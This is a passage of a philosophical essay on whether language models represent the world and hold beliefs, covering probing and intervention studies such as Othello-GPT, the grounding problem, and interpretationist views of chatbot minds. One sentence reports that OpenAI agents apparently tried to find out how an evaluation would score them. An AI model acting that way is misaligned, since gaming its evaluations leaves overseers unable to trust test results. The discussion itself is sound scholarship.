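A successful probe is not enough evidence without the intervention, because the probe itself may compute the information it seems to find in the network. Goldstein and Levinstein make this point about board games. If a network stored only the list of moves so far, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the position from the list, giving the false impression that the network had already done so.

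Interventions have supported the hypothesis that models represent grammatical number. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing information about number made a model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a similar intervention for the phrase "I ate these", in which changing the model's internal activity for "these" from plural to singular should make "apple" a more likely next word than "apples".

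The fourth step looks for misrepresentation, but it can't establish the standard of correctness by itself. The researcher has to assume that the state is supposed to track the subject's grammatical number. Otherwise she could say it tracks whatever activates it, and it would never be wrong. Grammatical number is also a property of words, so even complete success would not show that a network represents anything outside language.

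### The Othello experiments

In 2022, researchers tested whether a network trained only on sequences could represent something that the sequences don't describe. They used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied but not each disc's current colour.

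Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists with legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers gave it no rules and no information that the squares form a grid, so it received A4 only as the fourth item in the vocabulary.

Li and colleagues trained one version on about 140,000 championship games, minus a fifth kept for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games it had not seen, the first version's top choice was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time and the second's 0.01 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To find out whether the network had memorised games, they removed every game that began with one particular opening move, of the four possible, and trained it again. The error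 rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activity. Their best probe, itself a small neural network, got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, whereas the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network got 26 per cent wrong. Simpler *linear* probes, which only multiply each number in the activity by a fixed weight and add up the results, got at least 20 per cent wrong.

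*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so a disc's label changes every turn even if the disc is not flipped. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent. This weakens the worry that the probe computes the board state itself, because a linear probe only takes a weighted sum, which can do little to apply the rules of Othello.

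The intervention tested whether the network uses this information. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a row hold a black disc, a white disc and no disc, in that order, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the first disc were white, black could not play there unless the move trapped white discs along another line. So if the network relies on an internal record of the board, changing the first disc to white in that record should change which moves it predicts, even though the list of moves in its input stays the same.

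Li and colleagues adjusted the activity in small steps until their probe's output matched the changed disc. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers, the direction their probe had learned for "mine" or "yours", to the activity at each layer. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The average was 2.72 errors per position without an intervention, 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method, and 0.10 with their own. When Nanda and colleagues made the network treat an occupied square as empty, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

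The interventions even worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the network can't have been recalling a game that led to them. The edited activity also meets the requirement that a state can be wrong, because it misrepresents the game in the input and leads the network to predict moves that are illegal in that game.

The original network was small and processed only Othello games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which they trained to predict moves. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and found that the different models had learned very similar features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

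### A model of the board or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that the network often computes the legal moves before it has worked out the full position. From about the thirtieth move, when half the squares are full, the right moves increasingly often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. They suggest that the network uses a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. The network still makes some use of its record of the board at this stage, since interventions in late positions left only 0.11 errors on average.

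Millière and Buckner report research from 2024 which suggests that Othello-GPT learned to work out the board using many separate rules rather than a single, consistent method. Each rule seems to cover a small part of the board, and although the rules sometimes conflict, together they usually give the right answer. Other researchers had disappointing results in 2024 when they examined the maps of a city that networks had learned from navigation tasks.

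These findings count against the claim that the network has a unified understanding of Othello, but they don't show that it fails to represent the individual squares. A taxi driver who has learned thousands of separate turnings can be right or wrong about each one without being able to picture the whole city. The intervention result shows that the network uses its record of a disc, whether one simple rule or many clumsy ones produced that record.

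There is also no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its record to try out future moves. A chess player can imagine moving her queen, see that she would lose it, and choose another move. Some cognitive scientists reserve the term "world model" for representations that support this sort of planning. Othello-GPT does meet a weaker definition, which requires only that its internal states mirror the structure of the board and that its success depends on their doing so.

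### Evidence from larger models

Large models that people use for many purposes are much harder to study than Othello-GPT, which is a laboratory network. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the names of places and events to Llama-2, a model trained only on text. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the results, linear probes could recover roughly where a place is and when an event happened, and plotting the recovered locations produces a recognisable map of the world. A result like this supports the information condition, but showing that a model uses the map requires an intervention.

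The best evidence from a commercial model that Goldstein and Levinstein describe is work published in 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic. Researchers traced the steps by which the model got from a particular input to its output. They described these steps in terms of *features*, patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or topic. Three of their findings bear on representation:

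- When the model wrote rhyming poetry, features for the rhyming word became active before it had written the line that led up to that word.
- It answered some factual questions by combining facts that it had stored separately.
- The same central features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate machinery for each language handled only the last stage.

The last finding suggests that the features are not tied to particular words. The spelling of "bridge" does not explain a feature that is also active for "pont" and the Chinese word. The finding about facts is some evidence of conceptual content, because Evans required that a thinker be able to recombine the elements of her thoughts. But this kind of tracing explains how a model handled particular inputs. It does not establish that the model can recombine everything it represents, or that a feature shared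 by three languages is about bridges rather than just what people write about them.

Researchers have also looked for methods that don't require them to guess in advance what a network might represent. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity down into features without labelled examples, and have found thousands in Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model. Some of these features respond to pictures as well as text, and researchers can change the model's behaviour by turning them up. In 2026 Karvonen and colleagues described *activation oracles*, language models trained to take another network's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary English. The oracles have uncovered undesirable traits that further training had introduced into a model. They need the same caution as probes, because an oracle is itself a language model and some of its answer may come from its own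 stored information rather than the activity it was given.

Goldstein and Levinstein also list failures. In 2024 researchers described a *reversal curse*, in which a model handles a statement of the form "A is B" but fails with "B is A". This is a problem for treating the model's stored facts as beliefs, because Davidson held that a belief's identity depends partly on such connections. GPT-4o and models of similar quality also failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what other people know. These are older models, and failing to draw a conclusion doesn't prove that a model lacked the information it needed. But the failures suggest that a model may be able to use what it represents in one context and not in another.

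### How training could connect a network to the world

Even if some activity carries information about bridges and the network uses it, that does not explain why the activity is about bridges rather than the word "bridge". In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem about computers that manipulate symbols. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where each string of characters leads to more strings and never to a thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for neural networks the *vector grounding problem*, because these networks work with vectors instead of symbols.

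Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one representation with another. If the vector for "bridge" lies close to the vector for a photograph of a bridge, we still need to know what makes the second vector about a bridge. They think the answer combines information and function. A network's indirect connection with bridges, through the people who wrote its training text, can supply the information. The harder question is whether the network's states have the function of carrying that information.

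Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that training a network to predict the next word could give its internal states the function of representing the world. The training error depends only on whether the network predicted the next token. If a newspaper in the training text wrongly reported that a bridge was closed, the network lowers its error by predicting "closed", even though the bridge was open. So its internal states seem to have the function of tracking text.

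Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state can have a further function as well as an immediate one. Heart muscle, for example, has the immediate function of contracting and the further function of moving blood. Likewise, a state might help to predict a token by tracking something in the world. They describe two ways training could select states for doing this.

Post-training is one way an internal state could acquire the function of tracking facts. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely. If an internal state survives this process because it helps the model's answers match the facts, then on a theory based on function, it is supposed to track those facts. It can have this function even if the model often gets things wrong, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

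Grindrod considers post-training too marginal to make a model's internal states represent the world, since it isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because simple animals have states that are about the world and a system could do impressive things without having any such states.

A more serious weakness of their example is that real judges reward what they believe to be accurate. Suppose all of them think that a bridge dates from 1890, when in fact it dates from 1910. A state that tracks the judges' opinion will do better in training than one that tracks the bridge. It is then unclear whether the state's function is to track bridges or opinions about bridges, just as it is unclear whether the frog's state is about flies or about flies and bees. The argument from post-training is most convincing where the facts decide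 which answer is rewarded, as when developers reward a model for writing a program that runs correctly.

The other way is through prediction itself. A bridge can be in only a few states, but there are many ways to write that it is closed. Memorising what follows each wording would take a network far more capacity than tracking whether the bridge is closed and using that to predict what comes next. Training should therefore favour networks that track the things people write about.

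Othello-GPT supports this argument. It was trained only to predict the next move, yet it developed a record of the board, because which moves are legal depends on the board. Butlin's doubt has little force for Othello, but it is harder to dismiss for ordinary text, since what people write depends on their errors, jokes and interests as well as on the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, with a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, and claim only that prediction can give states this function in limited areas.

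On their account, a camera or a body does not by itself give a model states about the world. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, is a poor candidate for such states because its training rewarded only correct matching. SayCan combines a language model with a robot, but its developers did not adjust the language model according to whether the robot's actions succeeded, so the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about. The robot would make a difference if they had, and developers do train some newer robots this way.

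Another consequence, which is harder to accept, is that an untrained network's states would be about nothing even if its random starting weights happened to match a trained model's exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold this view, as Davidson did about Swampman, although they think even brief training would begin to give the states content. Probes and interventions would give the same results for both networks, so these experiments alone can't establish function. We also need to know how a network was trained, and we need a theory that explains why its training matters.

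### One verdict on five theories

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from rival theories and argue that language models meet all of them. Three of the conditions are information, causal influence on behaviour and a history of selection. For selection, they point out that training keeps weights that reduce error, as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive. Unlike mutations, changes in weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference to function.

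A fourth condition, also from Fodor, is that representations should interact as they do in ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock. At first it memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After much more training it switched to a general method, which in effect places the numbers around a circle and adds by moving along it. This is good evidence against the claim that networks only memorise, but this kind of addition is still far from ordinary reasoning, such as working out that one will miss a meeting.

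The remaining condition is that the relations among representations should mirror the relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick tested this in 2022 with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples describing where the 1 was. After examples that involved only north and east, it could correctly describe positions to the south and west. Similarly, given the numerical codes that computers use for some shades of red, it could predict the codes for shades of blue.

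Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that it is an open question whether the models have beliefs and desires. They add that some of the conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet them to a small degree.

Their conclusion about representation is reasonable if it means that no leading theory rules representation out. It is too strong if it means that particular states in the models people use are representations, because the evidence for the different conditions comes from different systems: a network that continues Othello games, a network that adds, GPT-3, Llama-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting all the conditions at once, but it represents only a board game.

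### Content from conceptual role

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to begin with links between internal states and things. On a *conceptual role* account, which Ned Block developed in 1986, a concept gets its content from its connections with other concepts in a thinker's reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill draw on this idea to suggest that a model could learn some meanings from text. As Millière and Buckner report their argument, many meaningful concepts don't clearly refer to anything. For example, there are no perpetual motion machines, and nobody can point to justice. We grasp such concepts through their relations to others, as we grasp the concept of a perpetual motion machine through those of machine, motion and energy, so a model could learn them without any contact with the world.

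The account explains the experiments on colours and directions well, and it avoids Butlin's doubt, because tracking text is a good way to learn how people connect their concepts. It also fits logical words such as "and", whose meaning may be little more than the inferences they allow.

But a role does not by itself determine a truth condition. Patel and Pavlick's experiment with directions also shows the problem. GPT-3 did just as well when they rotated the grids, so that the words no longer matched the usual directions, and gave it new examples. The relations among north, south, east and west are the same after a quarter turn. So if a system had only those relations, nothing would determine which of its states was about north, or whether "The bridge is north of the town" was true. The examples determined this by connecting the words with positions in the grid.

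A defender could reply that directions are also connected with many other things, such as cold weather and the midday sun. These connections make it less likely that another set of things has exactly the same structure, but the account still describes one concept by its relations to others. Block himself questioned whether a role is a concept's content or only helps to determine it. His version also included connections with perception and action, which a model limited to text lacks. Another problem is that if every connection matters, the account leads to the extreme holism that Davidson denied he held.

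A model's states may also lack the right kind of role. Someone who infers that the bridge is closed treats the lowered barrier as a reason, whereas a network that puts a high probability on "closed" after "barrier" may only reproduce the pattern that such inferences leave in text. The tracing of separate facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku is some evidence that it does more than that. Conceptual role probably explains part of what makes a state about bridges and not about jetties, but the account needs to borrow from theories of information and function to explain how the state could be true of a particular bridge.

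### From representing to believing

Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say they do not claim that language models understand anything. A state can represent something without being a belief. For example, the responses of edge-detecting cells in the visual system represent edges, but they are not beliefs about edges. Beliefs require states that carry content, but so do many brain processes that involve no belief.

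Othello-GPT has a state that represents a certain square as holding the current player's disc. The state is nearly always accurate, it affects the network's predictions, and training selected it for doing so. It still differs in important ways from the commuter's belief that the bridge is closed. She can use that belief to choose a route, warn a friend or explain why the road is quiet, and she would give it up if she saw cars crossing. The network's only task is to predict legal moves. Its training didn't reward winning, so it doesn't even have a wish to win that could combine with the state. If Davidson is right that a belief about a tree requires general beliefs about trees, a belief about a disc requires some idea of what a disc is.

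A large language model has a much richer set of states, so the contrast is less stark. But a state's content does not determine which attitude, if any, the system has to it. Suppose a user asks a model for a story in which a named bridge is closed. To keep the plot consistent, the model may well need an internal state that represents the bridge as closed. A probe could detect that state, and an intervention on it could change the story so that a character crosses the bridge. If the model plans a route over the same bridge when asked for directions a moment later, the state was part of the story and not a belief about the bridge.

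## The view that explaining behaviour by beliefs is enough

Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways that the belief explains well, in combination with other beliefs and with desires. A commuter counts as believing that her bridge is closed because that belief explains why she leaves early, takes the ferry and warns her friend, and nobody has to find the belief in her brain first. If a model writes a story in which a bridge is closed but gives a user directions across the same bridge, an interpretationist would say that the directions, and whatever else the model does about the bridge, settle whether it believes the bridge is closed.

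### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the view its best-known form. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, sets out Dennett's three "stances", or ways of predicting what a thing will do.

From the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do by applying the laws of physics. This always works in principle but is impractical for anything complicated. From the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will do what its makers, or evolution, designed it to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and we predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. If a thirsty animal can see a stream, we expect it to go there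 and drink, unless it believes that a predator is waiting there. This method doesn't let us predict how fast the animal will go or which path it will take.

Dennett then claimed that a believer is "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". He did not think this made belief depend on the observer, because the pattern in a believer's behaviour exists whether or not anyone notices it. A physicist who tracked every particle in the commuter, but had no concept of belief, would miss what her early start, her ferry ticket and her phone call have in common.

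Dennett added two restrictions. We should adopt the intentional stance only if it lets us predict things we could not feasibly predict otherwise, and the contents we attribute should be no more detailed than the predictions need. He was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer, but it can't tell rooms from boilers, so at most it believes that something is too something. Lederman and Mahowald replace the restrictions with three tests. An explanation by beliefs and desires should be *accurate*, *powerful* (it makes predictions in many different circumstances) and *tractable* (the predictions are easy to work out). "The apple wants to reach the ground" is tractable but has no power, because we can't say when an apple will want this except by watching it fall. "She wants coffee" lets us predict that she will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow.

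Davidson also thought that attributing beliefs to a creature means finding it rational, but his interpreter relies on the sentences a speaker holds true. He denied thought to creatures without language, whereas Dennett's method applies to dogs and chess computers. Unlike Davidson's account, Dennett's method doesn't require a history of dealing with other speakers in a shared world.

David Lewis differs from both Davidson and Dennett. His 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", which shares its title with one of Davidson's, starts from all the physical facts about a person, including those inside the skull. In earlier work he had treated beliefs as inner states that we identify by their typical causes and effects. Frankish therefore calls Lewis's theory "deep", and Davidson's and Dennett's "shallow". Lewis takes successful prediction as evidence that someone has inner states of the right kind,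 whereas Dennett thinks that having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way. A follower of Lewis would still want to examine the internal states of a language model whose behaviour passed Dennett's test.

### What the stance predicts about a chatbot

Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot from OpenAI. It wrote that the novelist Balzac was married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where Sally should go if she wants to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. The chatbot answered all three questions correctly.

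Nobody could have predicted the answers by tracing signals through the network. From the design stance, we could predict only that the answers would be suitable, which is all we could predict about a chatbot that uses a language we don't know. But if we take the intentional stance and suppose that ChatGPT believes Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and has ordinary beliefs about weddings, we can predict the gist of every answer, which is about as much as we can predict this way with a person.

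In another trial ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Paris. Lederman and Mahowald explain how an interpretationist can allow for such errors. Suppose a model makes up the claim that a historian called Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing this false belief to the model may still help us predict, for example, that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu contradict one another, the attribution no longer predicts anything and we should drop it. If that happened on every subject, the model would have no beliefs. People also misremember and make slips of the tongue, and we don't conclude that they believe nothing.

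Lederman and Mahowald point out that nobody can use the model's weights and its training to predict words to work out what it will say about Lu. This is a reply to the possible objection that the weights and training already give us a complete explanation. They accept that such an explanation is accurate, but it has the same limitation as explaining why a friend bought coffee by describing her atoms.

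Investigators now also use the stance in their work. In its August 2026 report, METR, which evaluates AI systems, explained the behaviour of a group of OpenAI's agents mainly by saying that they were trying to find out how an evaluation would score them. An interpretationist would add that if such explanations keep succeeding where others fail, the agents really were trying to find this out.

### From one answer to a whole mind

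Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue for a much bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start with something any user can observe. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and gives the right answer. They then add a series of links between mental features:

1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what the words mean and how they combine.
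2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it.
3. Anything that knows something believes it. So ChatGPT believes that Paris is the capital of France.
4. Answering a question is a speech act, and speech acts are actions.
5. Anything that acts has intentions that guide its actions.
6. Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
7. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

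Cappelen and Dever base this view on observation rather than on interpretationism or any other theory of mind. They think observation is a safer starting point, because people discovered that other people have minds without probing neurons. Interpretationists can still welcome the argument, because they also reason from what a system does to what it believes and wants.

Cappelen and Dever use holism to argue that because ChatGPT has some beliefs, it must also have the others connected to them. Davidson argued in the opposite direction when he denied that the computer with the airline timetable knows when a flight leaves, because it lacks the connected beliefs. Both inferences are valid. Which one we should draw depends on whether we have better evidence that the system has the one belief or that it lacks the rest. The evidence clearly favoured Davidson in the timetable case, but against a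 current language model he would have to rely on his other arguments.

Cappelen and Dever stay neutral on whether the links hold by the nature of belief and action. They need only that each link is a reasonable inference. This makes the argument easier to accept but also weaker, because small doubts add up. Getting from answering to reasoning takes four links. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be only about two in three. Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that the links are not independent, since evidence of action strengthens the case for belief, and vice versa. But with a chatbot, nearly all of this evidence comes from a single source, the text it produces.

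Most sceptics will object to the starting point, saying that ChatGPT produced a sentence which a user could take as an answer, and that "it understood my question" already assumes a mind. When we say this of a person, we rely on knowing what people are like. ChatGPT's developer trained it on text by people who understood such questions, so we would expect similar sentences from it whether or not it understood. Cappelen and Dever have a stronger reply to those who cite the model's mistakes. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago. Their overall argument shows that someone who sincerely grants that ChatGPT answered her question has granted a great deal, but a sceptic can still refuse to grant it.

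Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism more narrowly, to explain how names a model coins can refer, given that introducing a name seems to require an intention. If we suppose a model intends "Oma" to stand for the tower on the left of its picture, we can predict what it will output when someone asks how tall Oma is or what stands beside it. If enough of these predictions succeed, an interpretationist concludes that the model has the intention, and its new names then refer in the same way as names people coin. Lederman and Mahowald stress that these would be undemanding attitudes, which don't require consciousness and which spiders and fish may also have.

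### One desire and one kind of act

Frankish accepts the intentional stance but reaches a far more modest conclusion than Cappelen and Dever. He grants that ChatGPT has millions of beliefs, including one about Balzac's wedding. But beliefs alone don't lead to action, so he asks what ChatGPT wants.

People tell each other things because they want to inform, warn or persuade. According to Frankish, taking the stance means attributing the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs that informing anyone would meet. It doesn't have to feed itself, reproduce or get on with its neighbours. But if it wants nothing, we can't treat its outputs as actions, and we lose the predictions that made the stance attractive.

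Frankish responds to this problem with the example of a chess computer, which has no needs either. We can predict its moves by supposing only that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it plays for the thrill of competition. Frankish suggests that a language model similarly wants to play what he calls the *chat game*. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to respond as a cooperative speaker would. Frankish takes the rules from Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules for one session, for instance by asking for fiction, which suspends the rule about truth.

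On this account, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believed he was, believed that saying so was a good move at that point, and wanted to play the game. The only kind of intentional action it performed was making a move. It did not assert, advise, warn or apologise, although its words may have affected a reader as if it had. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

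Frankish argues that people don't only play the chat game, because they do much besides talk, and we need many more desires to explain how their talk fits with the rest of what they do. This is a good argument, but it makes his conclusion depend on the kind of system he had in mind. Developers now build agents that search, write programs, run them and try again when they fail. If an agent spends hours trying to get a program to pass its tests, we can predict what it will do next much better by saying that it wants the program to work than by saying that it wants to play the chat game.

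Frankish could reply that the agent still has no needs. But Dennett himself tells us to work out an agent's desires from its place in the world and its *purpose*, in a passage that DeVita quotes in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. A system can have a purpose without having needs, so if we follow Dennett's wording, it is hard to see why training could give a model the desire to chat but not the desire to help.

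Frankish also considers whether ChatGPT's beliefs are only about sentences. It might believe only that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to use when the rules require a true one, and not that Balzac was married there. Frankish suspects that the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. If they do, he says, then on a shallow theory they state the same thing. Representationalists will find this hard to accept, because they are trying to discover whether a network's states track the world or only text.

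### Block's look-up table

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that can converse as well as any person for an hour but seems not to think. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are sensible. Each time an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. Block holds that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that the intelligence it displays is its programmers'. If he is right, behaving intelligently is not enough for having beliefs.

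Interpretationists often reply that such a machine is impossible. If the interrogator makes 20 remarks, each chosen from only 1,000 possibilities, the list must cover 10 to the power of 60 sequences, and the Earth contains only about 10 to the power of 50 atoms. Anything that really converses well must therefore work out its replies in a way that needs less storage. This is a good answer to anyone who says that a language model is just a giant look-up table, since no network could store so many replies, but it does not answer Block's question about what thinking is. If the machine would have no beliefs even though its behaviour fitted them perfectly, then having beliefs must consist in something other than behaving in a way that fits them.

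Lederman and Mahowald's discussion of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, suggests a different reply. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, that person would be wrong to attribute beliefs to it, because treating it as a look-up table predicts its behaviour better, including its blunders. Block's machine, however, makes no blunders during the hour. Only the look-up explanation predicts that it will stop making sense afterwards, but Block could delay that by lengthening the list.

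When we explain the commuter's behaviour by her belief about the bridge, we imply that her early start, her ferry ticket and her phone call have a common cause, and that all three would have been different if she had thought the bridge was open. Block's machine contains no such common cause. It stores the statement that the bridge is closed and the advice to take the ferry as separate entries, connected only by the programmers' beliefs. Someone could change the first entry without changing the second.

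An interpretationist can deal with Block's machine by requiring that a system's responses have common internal causes. This concedes that behaviour is not enough, but the requirement is modest, since it doesn't specify what the causes are made of or whether they resemble anything in a brain. Accounts that tie belief to the particular workings of human minds, which *AI Wellbeing* treats as an exception, require much more. Block's example gives these accounts little support, because the problem with his machine isn't that its workings are inhuman. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise require both internal representations and dispositions to act before crediting a chatbot with beliefs and desires. The interventions on Othello-GPT showed that a neural network can meet the modest requirement of common internal causes.

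### Whether the method finds minds everywhere

DeVita makes the opposite kind of complaint, about real machines to which interpretationists attribute attitudes. From the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat. DeVita thinks these stories make sense of the behaviour but aren't true. He adds that humans evolved to read the minds of creatures with nervous systems like their own, so this ability is probably misfiring when a chatbot's fluent text triggers it.

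The point about evolution gives us good reason to distrust a user's impression that someone is there. But interpretationists ask whether explanations by beliefs and desires predict more than the alternatives do, which doesn't depend on such impressions. People can be wrong about the answer, as anyone taken in by ELIZA would be. The vacuum cleaner probably fails the test, since "it turns when it hits something" covers nearly everything we want to know about it. Deep Blue is harder to dismiss. DeVita says that it may be crunching data rather than pondering moves, but interpretationists claim only that it has beliefs in Dennett's sense, which doesn't require it to ponder.

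DeVita's other reason is that psychological words mislead. His main example is a 2026 study by the company Anthropic, which found representations of emotion concepts that affect a model's outputs and described the model as having "functional emotions". He objects that theorists don't agree on what an emotion is, so the label confuses more than it explains. This objection is fair for emotions, which most people take to involve feeling something, but less convincing for beliefs. As Lederman and Mahowald note, ancient people attributed beliefs to one another correctly while being wrong about the body, so we evidently don't need an agreed theory of belief to explain behaviour by beliefs.

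DeVita proposes a neutral vocabulary instead. A system is in a *K-state*, which replaces knowledge, when it takes a query, finds the relevant stored information and outputs the one correct answer. It is in a *B-state*, which replaces belief, when its output comes with an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. It is in a *D-state*, which replaces desire, when it ranks the possible outputs by how well they serve a goal and gives the best one. These labels avoid suggesting feelings. But a simple database that finds the right train time seems to be in a K-state, so the new terms apply at least as widely as the ones they replace. The scheme also describes only a single query and its answer, whereas we attribute beliefs mainly to explain how one piece of information affects many different responses.

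In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a compromise. A system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, and whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs is a further question. DeVita thinks this makes the explanations hollow. Yet the predictions about Balzac's wedding are just as good if we call the state a quasi-belief, so an investigator loses nothing by using the weaker word. Interpretationists have to say that there is no further question, and here DeVita's worry has some force, because when they say that a chatbot has beliefs, they mean that its behaviour shows a certain pattern, but most of the public will take them to mean considerably more.

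### Whose beliefs they are

Frankish assumes that, in his conversation, the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv belonged to a copy of the model running on a server, though he mentions that it might have belonged to something as brief as a single chat session.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that the bare network can't have beliefs, because it only computes which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. A network may know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to attribute beliefs to the whole system in which developers embed the network, though he thinks a simple question-answering program has none. He regards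 the intentional stance as a harmless shorthand, as when we say that a phone thinks it is in the car park.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a model before any post-training to an improvising performer who can take any part that the conversation suggests. They argue that the characters appear to have beliefs and goals, but the model has none, and no character is its true self. If that is right, we may only learn about a character by taking the intentional stance. We can predict an actor's lines by working out what Hamlet, a fictional character, believes, but this doesn't mean that the actor believes his uncle is a murderer.

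They illustrate the difference with the game of 20 questions, in which one person thinks of an object and answers yes or no while another tries to guess it. Suppose a chatbot is answering, and the user eventually gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never chosen one.

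An interpretationist can accept all of this. If the chatbot had a piano in mind, it would name a piano every time. It doesn't, so attributing that thought to it fails the test of accuracy. We can test the belief about Balzac in the same way, by generating the answer many times. The attribution succeeds if nearly all the answers give Berdychiv and fails if they name many different towns. As Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge, the chatbot could also write down an object in hidden notes at the start. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, and one that recorded "piano" and stuck to it would have chosen a piano in the only sense that an interpretationist recognises.

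The comparison with Hamlet has limits too. Unlike Hamlet, an AI system can answer questions its makers didn't foresee, and with the right tools it can send emails. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that once role play has real effects through such tools, the difference between an agent acting for itself and one only playing the part begins to look moot.

That still leaves several things that could have the beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the main candidates:

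- *The model*, meaning the trained weights. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.
- *The hardware*. One conversation may pass through machines in New York, Texas and California, and one machine may serve many conversations at once.
- *The virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A difficulty is that some services switch between models partway through, so one conversation could involve two thinkers.
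- *The thread*, which is the conversation itself, including any change of model. Chalmers prefers this option.

According to interpretationism, we should attribute beliefs to whatever we can predict well with a simple and coherent set of attitudes. Suppose one user has told a model that a bridge is closed and another has told it that the same bridge is open. We can't predict what the model will tell either user if we attribute both beliefs to it, but we can if we attribute one belief to each conversation.

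The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. A model runs afresh for every token, and he argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one run with the next, which is too little to make up a continuing subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes on its earlier processing, by storing lists of numbers for each token that later steps use. By their count, when Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first hundred, it can draw on 64,000 connections to this stored processing (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 earlier tokens), and each carries 128 numbers.

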